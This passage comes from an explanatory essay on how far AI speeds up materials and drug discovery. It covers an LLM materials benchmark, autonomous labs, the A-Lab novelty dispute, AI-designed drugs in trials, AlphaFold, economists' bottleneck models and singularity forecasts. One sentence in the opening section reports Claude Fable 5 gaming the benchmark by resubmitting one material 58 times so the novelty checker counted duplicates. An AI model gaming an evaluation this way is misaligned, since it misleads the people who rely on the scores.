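Language models can now run such searches themselves, but they have trouble explaining how to make what they find. In *Material Discovery Bench*, the company Discovered Materials' own test, seven models looked for electrical insulators that conduct heat well enough for stacked computer chips. The models averaged between 1.3 and 4.0 computed candidates per run and found more than 500 in total. Each candidate also needed a recipe, which a language model graded against criteria written by experts. Only one had a plausible recipe, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company was still trying to make the material.

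The test required candidates to keep their structure when their atoms vibrate. This is a weaker condition than lying on the hull, so some candidates may be hard to make with any recipe. The models also exploited gaps in the rules. In one earlier run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with ever larger repeating units, and the novelty checker did not recognize the duplicates. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the results may already be out of date.

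Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, told a recent forum that AI had been very active in materials discovery for five or six years but that he had seen no major breakthrough. Zhan (2026) reports the remark in *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗*, a Guangming Daily article on whether AI will replace materials scientists. This is one scientist's impression, and new materials usually take 10 to 20 years to reach engineering use, so those GNoME predicted in 2023 have had little time to do so.

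Chemists already have more than 100,000 structures of porous metal-organic frameworks. In the same article, the chemist Jürgen Caro says the important task is to keep the existing ones stable and reusable in the presence of moisture and impurities, rather than to develop another 100,000.

Alloys are the most promising counterexample in Zhan's article. A professor at Northwestern University says that developing one used to take perhaps 20 years and may now take between six months and three years, because AI helps engineers balance strength, corrosion resistance, ease of manufacture and price. The article names no particular alloy, so this is weak evidence. But the claim is plausible, because many useful alloys are disordered mixtures to begin with, and engineers can improve an alloy they already know how to make by adjusting the proportions of its ingredients.

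## How much faster do autonomous laboratories reach a result?

Someone still has to make a predicted material and measure its properties. Autonomous laboratories speed this up because their software chooses more informative experiments and their robots carry them out faster. In published comparisons, the software typically needs about a sixth as many experiments as the alternative, which is usually choosing experiments at random. The robots can save even more time. But in the best-known case, the A-Lab in Berkeley, the robots made samples faster than the software could reliably identify them, and the team later said that the materials it had called "novel" were not necessarily new to science.

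### The experiment loop

An autonomous laboratory repeats four steps:

1. A surrogate model fitted to the experiments so far predicts the result of each untried experiment and how far off that prediction might be.
2. A rule turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the software picks the experiment with the highest score.
3. Robots carry out that experiment and measure the result.
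4. The software adds the result to its data and refits the surrogate.

Almost all the laboratories that Adesiji, Wang and colleagues reviewed in *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2025) use a version of this loop called Bayesian optimization. The surrogate is often a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar conditions give similar results. Its predictions become less certain as conditions get further from those already tested.

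Suppose a manufacturer wants the hardest possible varnish and can adjust the oven temperature and baking time. After ten trials, the hardest sample scores 63 out of 100. The table shows what a surrogate might predict for three untried settings, using invented numbers.

| Setting | Predicted hardness | Uncertainty | Score, weight 0 | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 3 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
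| 170 °C, 25 minutes | 64 | 4 | 64 | 68 | 76 | 2.1 |
| 150 °C, 35 minutes | 60 | 9 | 60 | 69 | 87 | 2.3 |
| 200 °C, 10 minutes | 52 | 12 | 52 | 64 | 88 | 1.2 |

One common rule multiplies the uncertainty by a chosen weight and adds it to the prediction. With a weight of 0, the software picks 170 °C, which has the best prediction but little chance of a large gain. With a weight of 3, it picks 200 °C, mainly because nobody has tried anything similar. With a weight of 1, it picks 150 °C. Another popular rule, expected improvement, calculates the average amount by which the new sample would beat 63, counting any worse sample as zero. This rule also leads the software to pick 150 °C.

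If the robot bakes that sample and measures a hardness of 71, the surrogate's predictions for similar settings go up and become less uncertain. The next choice may be 155 °C for 30 minutes, or settings where the predictions are still very uncertain.

### Measuring the gain

The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference search needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the guided search needs. The enhancement factor is the best result of the guided search divided by the best result of the reference search after the same number of experiments.

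Suppose the guided search first reaches a hardness of 80 on its 20th sample, and a random search first reaches it on its 100th. The acceleration factor is 100/20, or 5. If the best of the random search's first 20 samples has a hardness of 70, the enhancement factor is 80/70, or about 1.14.

The enhancement factor depends on the scale of measurement. Adding 100 to every hardness score doesn't change the varnish, but it lowers the factor to 180/170, or 1.06. The acceleration factor doesn't have this problem, but it depends on how good a result the researchers want. A random search needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one of the best 1% of settings, and 693 for one of the best 0.1%. A guided search can follow the trend in its results towards better settings, so its advantage usually grows as the target gets harder.

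### What the published comparisons found

In a review, Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving labs (another name for autonomous laboratories), of which only about 40% had measured performance against another method. The review covers 42 studies with 63 comparisons. The acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tend to be higher when there are more conditions to adjust.

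The enhancement factor usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable condition, which would be 20 to 40 samples for the varnish. After that, random search gradually catches up. When studies compare the best value of a property, the enhancement factor is only between 1 and 2. Other studies count how many good samples each search found, and these report factors as high as 23. In one experiment on solar-cell films, a guided search found four times as many high-performing films within 85 process conditions as an evenly spread sample.

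Of the 33 acceleration factors in the review, 19 come from replaying a search on a table of old results and 7 from computer models, rather than from two competing sets of new experiments. The highest, 100, comes from a simulation based on real data about palladium films. In it, 100 guided steps did as well as 10,000 random ones at combining high conductivity with a low processing temperature.

The review classes the other seven as experimental. Their median is higher, at 18, but at least one is misleading. A laboratory called Smart Dope first tested 150 evenly spread recipes for light-emitting nanocrystals, the best of which emitted 151 photons for every 100 absorbed. Its guided search then reached 158 in four rounds. The reported acceleration factor, 37.5, is 150 divided by 4. But the guided search had learned from the first 150 recipes, so reaching 158 took more than 150 experiments.

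Random choice is also a weak baseline, since chemists don't pick experiments at random. In a simple search for the best synthesis temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10. In a harder test, 50 expert chemists and an optimizer each tried to improve the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable conditions. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, because they already knew some chemistry. By the 15th experiment the optimizer was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. The software's advantage over experts can therefore be much smaller than sixfold when there are few conditions to adjust.

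### Why the search space matters

A search's enhancement factor over a typical random sample cannot exceed the ratio of the best possible result to a typical one. If a typical varnish setting gives a hardness of 60 and the best possible one gives 84, the limit is 84/60, or 1.4. Adesiji and colleagues call this ratio the contrast. In simulated searches on artificial spaces with a single peak, they found that contrast largely determined the enhancement factor but had little effect on the acceleration factor.

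In the simulations, the number of experiments a guided search needed grew in proportion to the steepness of the peak. On a broad peak, a few measurements show which way is up. Measurement noise increased the number further, especially for the steepest peaks. Random search did even worse on steep peaks, so guidance helped more there.

This can't continue indefinitely. The surrogate saves experiments only because similar conditions usually give similar results. If one setting works and all the others give the same poor result, the failures contain no clue about where to look, and a guided search is no better than a random one. The worst cases in the hardness proofs are similar.

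### Better choices and faster robots

Acceleration factors compare the number of experiments needed rather than the time taken. If software cuts the number of experiments by a factor of 6 and a robot does 10 times as many per day, the search is 60 times faster. Adesiji and colleagues note that reports of total acceleration range from 2-fold to 1,000-fold, so it matters whether a report describes fewer experiments, faster experiments, or both.

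Preparing many samples at once saves time, but it can make the samples less well chosen. If a robot prepares 100 at once, the software has to choose all 100 before any results are available. Speed comparisons often leave out preliminary experiments, such as those that establish which temperatures are worth trying. A laboratory has to run many searches to make up for the time those experiments take.

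North Carolina State University's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (May 2026) describes a search for light-emitting nanocrystals by PoLARIS, the university's autonomous laboratory. PoLARIS ran each experiment in a tiny droplet flowing through a tube. It completed 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, and found what the university calls the best material of its kind. The announcement compares this with human-led searches that take years, but that comparison combines the benefits of faster experiments and better choices. Without a second search on the same equipment that chose experiments another way, we can't tell how much the software contributed.

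### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic solids. Work with solids is harder to automate than work with liquids because robots have to handle powders and furnaces. The team had to adapt most of the equipment and build some from scratch, including a shaker that removes the baked material from its container (Berkeley Lab, *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future*, 2023).

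Each of its searches aims to make one predicted compound, unlike tuning a varnish. Software proposes a recipe based on published ones, and robots mix and heat the ingredients. An X-ray instrument then measures the product, and a program checks whether the target has formed. If it hasn't, the software changes the recipe and the process repeats.

Berkeley Lab (2023) announced that its A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days (71%). The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, and data from Google DeepMind's GNoME provided an extra check on their stability. Berkeley Lab compared this with the months a human researcher can take to create one new material.

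The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop soon questioned whether the A-Lab's products had been identified correctly and whether they were new. They and their colleagues reanalysed the published data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). They looked most closely at 36 products in which the target supposedly made up at least half of the sample, including two that had needed human help. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36.

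| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray data very badly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted ordering of atoms, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

The most common problem is failing to recognize that a compound is disordered, which also affected GNoME and MatterGen. For example, five of the A-Lab's products were oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal, and chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

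X-ray diffraction makes it easy to mistake a known compound for a new one. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and Rietveld refinement adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. When the predicted and known structures have nearly identical patterns, a good match to one doesn't rule out the other. Leeman and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether known compounds could explain the data before claiming a new one. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive.

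Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples", but said the goal was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do without that help. This is a reasonable defence of the automation experiment, but claiming to have discovered new materials still requires identifying them correctly.

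### The correction

The team published a correction more than two years after the original paper. *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese book on autonomous science, dates the correction to 19 January 2026 and gives the new totals.

| | Original paper | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 | 36 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Materials described in the title | "novel" | "inorganic" |

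In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. Their manual reanalysis of the X-ray patterns, checked by outside reviewers, confirmed 36 of the 40 and left 4 inconclusive. They also say that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

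The team therefore conceded the main point about novelty but stood by most of its identifications. The 36 confirmed successes differ from the 36 products in the critics' table, which leaves out products that were less than half target compound. The two sides still seem to disagree about what some of the products are. Tin and antimony, for example, scatter X-rays almost identically, so reanalysing the same patterns can't show whether those atoms are ordered, and other measurements would be needed.

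Making 36 compounds in 17 days, or about two a day, is still impressive for robots working with powders. But the comparison with the months it takes to create a new material no longer holds, because many of the products were probably known compounds or close relatives of them. We also can't tell from the success rate how many experiments a chemist would have needed to make the same targets.

Software for identifying products has improved since then. *Dara* (Fei, 2025) describes a program that searches all plausible combinations of compounds that could explain an X-ray pattern. When several explanations fit, the program lists them so that researchers can choose among them using expert judgment or further measurements. This addresses the critics' complaint that the A-Lab didn't consider alternatives.

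### A language model plans 36,000 reactions

An ordinary optimizer can only adjust the conditions that people give it. A language model can also draw on published research to suggest ingredients or changes to a procedure, and write instructions for the robots. The models in Discovered Materials' test did this kind of planning with simulations. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a real laboratory and published the results in February 2026.

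GPT-5 designed experiments to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell components instead of in living cells. Ginkgo's robots ran the experiments, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports a 40% lower cost per gram and a 27% higher yield of protein per litre than the previous best. R&D World gives the new cost as $422 per gram, which implies an earlier cost of about $700. The project took six months and more than 36,000 reactions, or about 200 a day.

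This is good evidence that a language model can run a long series of experiments and get a useful result. It doesn't give an acceleration factor, because the result was compared with a published benchmark and not with another search using the same robots. The improvement could have come from GPT-5's choices, the number of reactions, or both. A fair comparison would give a conventional optimizer the same 36,000 reactions.

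The task also suited automation because the protein was a standard test protein that glows green, so instruments can easily measure how much a reaction has made. The A-Lab's software had to identify the solids in a mixed powder, which is harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations of the GPT-5 project significant, and the result for one protein may not carry over to others.

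### Making every sample at once

Some researchers avoid the problem of choosing experiments by running a very large number of them. In 2019 Edward Kluender, Chad Mirkin and colleagues at Northwestern University described "megalibraries", chips that carry more than 10 million tiny features of varying size and composition. They used one to screen gold-copper particles and found that the most active at growing carbon nanotubes was Au₃Cu, which nobody had known could grow them.

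The drug company Recursion applies a similar idea to cells. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, its robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. Cameras photograph how the cells respond to each treatment.

If a laboratory can test everything, a guided search has no advantage because the order of the tests doesn't matter. Testing everything works well when there are only a few adjustable conditions. Ten values for each of four conditions make 10,000 combinations, which Recursion's robots could test in under an hour if each test were as easy as the ones they already run. Nine conditions make a billion combinations, which would take almost nine years at the same rate. The measurements also have to be as fast as the robots that make the samples, so a large library of samples is little help if each one needs a month of battery cycling.

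Researchers also use libraries to test guided-search software, and one library of 2,121 metal-oxide catalysts has become a standard test. When researchers replayed searches on it, the best software found top catalysts with up to 20 times fewer experiments than random choice.

Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited". Beam has a commercial interest in this view, but it points to a weakness of both libraries and ordinary optimizers, which search only the range of possibilities that someone has set for them.

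### What people still do

People still set the goal and usually the range of the search. Researchers at North Carolina State University chose the ingredients and set PoLARIS to search for bright, lead-free nanocrystals. PoLARIS varied the amounts, the temperature and the reaction time. It could not have found a better material that required an ingredient the researchers had left out.

Autonomous laboratories still need people to keep the machines working. In the A-Lab's early days, Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to one instrument so the robots could press its start button. Scientific American reports that the laboratory now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but a jammed rack or a spilled sample can still stop it. The system then alerts a graduate student, who checks the cameras from home and tries to fix the problem.

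Automation can still greatly reduce the number of people a project needs. At the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, one engineer and one microbiologist run a $1 million automated system that isolates microbes from the guts of cattle.

Interpreting the results is harder to automate, especially for inorganic solids. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in the dispute, told Chemistry World in 2024 that a knowledgeable person would have to check what the A-Lab had made until software could handle mixed atomic positions. Newer programs do more of this work, but someone still has to resolve ambiguous cases, if necessary with a different kind of measurement, and search the literature for earlier reports of the same compound.

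## How much cheaper does discovery as a whole become?

Learned models and autonomous laboratories speed up the search for a promising molecule or material, but turning one into a product takes years more. In the best-documented drug project, AI seems to have shortened the early work by about three years. Nobody has yet shown that finished drugs or materials cost much less as a result. The best-known study to report large gains in a materials laboratory relied on data that MIT now says it has no confidence in.

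### From candidate to product

A new material usually starts as a composition that someone predicts or finds by experiment. Chemists make a small sample, measure it and adjust the recipe. Engineers then have to produce the material in bulk, build it into a battery or an engine part, and check that it survives years of use. The whole process usually takes 10 to 20 years. Figures for each stage are easier to find for drugs, because regulators require most drugs to go through a similar series of human trials.

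A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein whose activity researchers want to change. They look for molecules that bind to it, improve the best ones and test them on cells and animals. *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine* puts this preclinical work at five and a half years and about a third of the total cost. The table shows the stages that follow. The trial sizes, times and pass rates are US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), and the average costs come from an opinion article by Santoro (2026).

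| Trial | Main question | Time | Average cost | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | $4 million | 70% |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | $13 million | 33% |
| Phase 3, 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | $20 million, often far more | 25–30% |

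Multiplying the pass rates gives a success rate of about 6%. For comparison, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* estimates under 5% for cancer drugs, and *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) reports an estimate of 12% for all drugs.

Santoro estimates that bringing one drug to market costs roughly $2.6 billion and attributes most of that to trials and the failures within them. But by the averages in the table, a company needs about 16 Phase 1 trials, 11 Phase 2 trials and 4 Phase 3 trials for each success, which together cost only about $280 million. The rest must come from laboratory work, trials much larger than average, and the cost of tying up money for a decade or more. Cheaper laboratory work may therefore save more than Santoro suggests.

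### A thousandfold faster search

Suppose a project takes ten years, and the search for a candidate takes two of them. If a surrogate makes the search a thousand times faster, those two years shrink to about 18 hours. The other eight years stay the same, so the whole project becomes only 1.25 times faster. The general formula is

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of the time that the search used to take and s is how many times faster it becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With p at 0.2, a tenfold faster search already gives an overall speedup of 1.22, and an infinitely fast one gives 1.25. This is why potentials that run thousands of times faster than DFT, or a laboratory that needs a sixth as many experiments, can have little effect on the date when a product goes on sale.

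Drug developers have more to gain, because their early work takes longer. If preclinical work in a 12-year project fell from 5.5 years to 1.5, the whole project would take 8 years and be 1.5 times as fast.

### Better candidates fail less often

In the bottleneck calculation, a faster search finds the same candidate sooner. Researchers can also use the speed to examine more candidates and pick a better one. Suppose each attempt costs $100 million and one in ten succeeds, so each success costs $1 billion. If better candidates raise the success rate to one in five, each success costs $500 million, even though no stage takes less time or money.

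Szalay, writing for the OECD, calculates that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step, for instance from 30% to 24%, would halve the total cost of a drug project. The trial figures above give nearly the same result. The next table uses them to compare several improvements. It takes the Phase 3 pass rate as 27.5% and leaves out laboratory work and the cost of capital.

| Change | Drugs entering trials that succeed | Trial spending per success |
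|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | $280 million |
| Phase 1 pass rate rises from 70% to 87.5% | 8% | $270 million |
| Phase 2 pass rate doubles to 66% | 13% | $180 million |
| Failures fall by a fifth in every phase | 15% | $140 million |

A higher pass rate in Phase 1 saves little, because those trials are cheap and most of the extra drugs that pass go on to fail in more expensive trials. A surrogate therefore reduces costs most if it predicts the property that causes late failures.

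The same reasoning applies to materials. If Di Gianluca and colleagues had tried to make only the predicted compounds that met their three extra criteria, they would have needed fewer than two attempts per success instead of about four. But they chose those criteria with hindsight, and a new material still faces other hurdles after it has been made in the laboratory.

Szalay also cites an estimate that AI guidance at every stage could save slightly over $1 billion per new drug. This projection assumes that developers concentrate on the uses with the most impact. According to a McKinsey report cited by Beasley, current spending goes mainly to molecule design, where the technology works best, and not to proving that drugs work.

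### How AI-discovered drugs do in trials

In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group published the most widely quoted figures on how AI-discovered drugs perform in clinical trials. According to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, they found 75 such drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 with Phase 1 results, 21 succeeded (87.5%), compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. Of the 10 with Phase 2 results, 4 succeeded, which is about the usual rate.

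*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it, which are the kinds of properties that models can learn from chemical data. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. Often nobody has the data needed to predict this, so the obstacle is missing information rather than slow calculation.

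This explanation is plausible, but ten drugs are too few to confirm it. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%, so AI could have improved Phase 2 results a great deal or made them worse. The Phase 1 result is stronger, but it has other weaknesses. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that companies reported many of the outcomes themselves and use the label "AI-discovered" in different ways. Many of the drugs also act on well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely regardless of how the molecule was designed.

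Boston Consulting Group estimated that AI-designed drugs have a 9–18% chance of reaching the market, compared with 5–10% for other drugs. As Santoro points out, the whole gain comes from Phase 1, so it would reduce the cost of each success by less than the half that the simple example suggests. If the Phase 1 pass rate rose from 50% to 87.5%, trial spending per success would fall by about 12%. Companies would also save the laboratory work on the candidates they no longer need.

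More results are on the way, but Phase 2 data are still scarce. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase 1 and 8 Phase 2. In one prominent failure, Recursion dropped REC-994 in 2025 after early signs of a benefit did not last.

As of November 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, with a decision due in early 2027. Its status as an AI-discovered drug is disputed because the company that discovered it used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

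Some companies are now trying to predict the trials themselves. Beasley reports that a start-up called BioinvestGPT simulated a late-stage trial of a muscular dystrophy drug in July 2026 and predicted no significant benefit. The real trial later missed its goal. The company got five of six such predictions right, but coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence. Still, a tool that could reliably predict late-stage failures would save far more than another way to design molecules.

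### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the most advanced drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, by blocking a protein called TNIK. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that identifying the target and refining the molecule took about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years. Insilico says it cost about $2.6 million to reach a candidate ready for safety tests.

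Human trials began in 2021. In a Phase 2a trial, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Twelve weeks is short for a disease that usually worsens over years. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase 3 trial in July 2026, and the first patient received a dose that September. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that the Phase 3 trial involves about 320 patients, each followed for 52 weeks.

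The discovery work therefore took a year and a half, and reaching Phase 3 took about five years more. If discovery had taken the usual four and a half years, the project would have needed about 9.5 years to get this far instead of 6.5. That makes it roughly 1.5 times faster so far, but the ratio will shrink as the Phase 3 trial and the regulator's review add time that AI has not shortened. Part of the speed also didn't come from AI. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* notes that the company skipped a larger Phase 2b trial in China. Comparing one successful project with an industry average also can't show how much time AI usually saves.

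### What AlphaFold changed

The release of AlphaFold's predictions was close to a natural experiment on removing a bottleneck. Measuring one protein structure can cost $100,000 or more, and in July 2021 researchers suddenly got free predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins.

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that the number of newly measured structures hardly changed after AlphaFold's release. More than 60% of the structures near the end of the study used data collected after the release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. They used AlphaFold to make the experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the usual way to turn measurements into a structure needs a similar known structure to start from. For proteins with no measured relative, the share solved this way rose by 21 percentage points once AlphaFold could supply the starting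 structure.

Hill and Stein give two explanations for why the experiments continue. The first is that predictions are an imperfect substitute. In a comparison they cite, about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. An experiment can also show the protein bound to a particular drug. The second explanation is that structural biologists prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, whether or not it is still worth the money.

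Hill and Stein then looked at research from 2017 to 2024 on 546,646 proteins. Proteins that already had a measured structure gained little from AlphaFold, so they served as the comparison group. Basic research on the others rose by 15–40% relative to that group. Some of this may be a shift in attention from familiar proteins to neglected ones, so total research did not necessarily rise by as much. Hill and Stein found no matching rise in early drug experiments on the proteins with newly predicted structures, but that result is noisy, covers only three years and leaves out work that companies keep private.

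A study by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), supported by Google DeepMind, seems more positive. Google DeepMind (2025) summarizes it as finding that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40% more novel protein structures, and that work linked to AlphaFold is twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. AlphaFold users can submit more structures than other researchers even if the total number stays flat. Hill and Stein cite evidence that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, so part of the 40% difference may exist because its users were already more productive. In *AI and science are colliding*, the Innovation Growth Lab calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

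### The materials programmes and a disowned paper

In 2011 the United States launched the Materials Genome Initiative to cut both the time and the cost of developing a new material by at least half. China later set up a programme with the same goals. Zhan reports that in late 2026 Zhang Zengzhi, secretary-general of the Chinese Materials Research Society, said the world had still not generally achieved either goal. This is one official's judgement, not a measurement, but if he is right, more than a decade of investment in calculated databases did not halve development time or cost. Most of the tools in this field are much newer than the programmes, and Zhang expects AI to shorten development considerably.

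MIT does not trust the data in a paper that seemed, for about six months, to offer much better evidence. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted the paper in November 2024. It was about an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* (2025) reports its main claims, which were that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. These figures would have answered the question directly, because they covered the gains from the laboratory through to the product.

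The paper spread quickly. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered it, according to Futurism. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a March 2025 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, among its documents on the case. MIT had already begun a confidential review by then.

On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) says that the university asked for the paper to be withdrawn and that its author had left MIT. It does not give the review's findings because of student privacy rules. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, said they were speaking out because the paper was still influencing projections about AI and science, and they asked people not to rely on it.

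The remaining evidence covers only parts of the process, such as the number of experiments in a guided search, the time to a drug candidate, or the number of papers about a protein. None of it measures how much more a whole industrial laboratory produces. The disowned figures aren't reliable evidence for or against large gains.

### Bottlenecks in economists' models

Economists have tried to work out what AI could do for research as a whole by treating it as a set of tasks that depend on each other. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes the rate of progress proportional to

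(average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

where r is how much of each task gets done. The parameter θ (theta) sets how badly a neglected task holds back the rest. Suppose there are two equally important tasks, each at a level of 1, and a machine raises one of them without limit. If θ is 0, progress also rises without limit. If θ is −1, progress can only double, because the other task holds it back.

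In Jones's main example, a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour inputs. The table shows how much research could speed up if these inputs became infinitely productive but people still did all the tasks they do now.

| θ | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No limit |
| −1/2 | 3.4 times |
| −1 | 2.25 times |
| Minus infinity | 1.5 times |

The figure of 2.25 is 1.5 × 1.5. With θ at −1, removing the tasks that machines do gives a factor of 1.5, as in Amdahl's law. Researchers can then spend the money saved on the remaining tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5. But AI can't replace every microscope, building and chemical. If it improves only half of these inputs, the limit falls to 1.44.

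AI can speed up research much more by taking over people's tasks than by improving on the tasks machines already do. With θ at −1, an infinitely capable AI could make research four times faster by taking over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times faster by taking over 90%. For a tenfold speedup, even that AI would have to take over roughly half of them.

The result therefore depends heavily on θ. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. Those estimates come from differences among human researchers, so the right value for AI is less certain. Jones also argues from experience that θ must be low. He notes that computers do regression calculations in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not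 advanced at anything like that rate.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a similar model for the whole economy and call the slow tasks "weak links". They assume even stronger bottlenecks, equivalent to a θ of −4. They describe their numbers as very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation proceeds. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the strength of the bottlenecks stops mattering once AI has automated the weak links. This also holds in Benjamin Jones's model, where the limit disappears if no human tasks remain and machines keep improving. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones likewise expects growth to accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

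The two sides disagree mainly about how soon machines can take over the last tasks. In drug development, some of those tasks take a long time even if machines do them. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial has to follow each patient for a year, and a faster computer could shorten that only if regulators accepted predictions in place of some observations.

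## What follows for forecasts of faster science?

Forecasts for AI-driven science range from a doubling of research productivity in ten years to a century of progress in biology in ten years or less. People have argued about such forecasts for more than a decade, with both sides drawing examples from chemistry. The hardness proofs are a weak reason to expect slow progress, because they don't cover the typical cases that scientists mostly work on. The time experiments take is a much better reason, and the main forecasts differ mostly in how much AI reduces that time.

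### Naam's argument from chemistry

Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, used chemistry to argue against a sudden "singularity". Naam, a science-fiction writer, published the first version in 2014. In the scenario he rejects, the first AI smarter than people designs a still smarter one, which does the same in even less time, until AI is far beyond us. His argument runs roughly as follows:

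1. Solving the Schrödinger equation exactly is hopeless for more than a few electrons.
2. Even the fastest approximations, which are also the least accurate, take time that grows as N².
3. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet chemistry is still hard.
4. Designing intelligence is probably a similar kind of problem, so each improvement will be smaller than the last.

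Naam illustrates the last step with N² growth. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, since the square root of 2 is about 1.4. The next successor would gain only 19%, and the one after that 9%. The whole series of gains would only double the first AI's intelligence, which is far from a runaway process.

The second premise is now out of date. The computing time for learned interatomic potentials grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, and the best ones closely match density functional theory (DFT) on structures similar to those in their training data. This weakens Naam's example more than his conclusion, because he used chemistry only as an analogy for designing intelligence. Nobody knows whether the difficulty of designing intelligence grows as N², or what N would be.

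Naam's example of the chip company Intel is better evidence. Tens of thousands of people there use computers to design better chips, which then help them design the next ones. Chips improved enormously, but each doubling took about the same amount of time. The example doesn't depend on complexity theory, and it suggests that a feedback loop can run for decades without speeding up, perhaps because some of its steps don't get any faster.

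### Gwern's reply

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern broke this kind of argument into premises and rejected each one. The last column of the table compares those premises with the evidence from chemistry and biology.

| Premise | Gwern's reply | Evidence from chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
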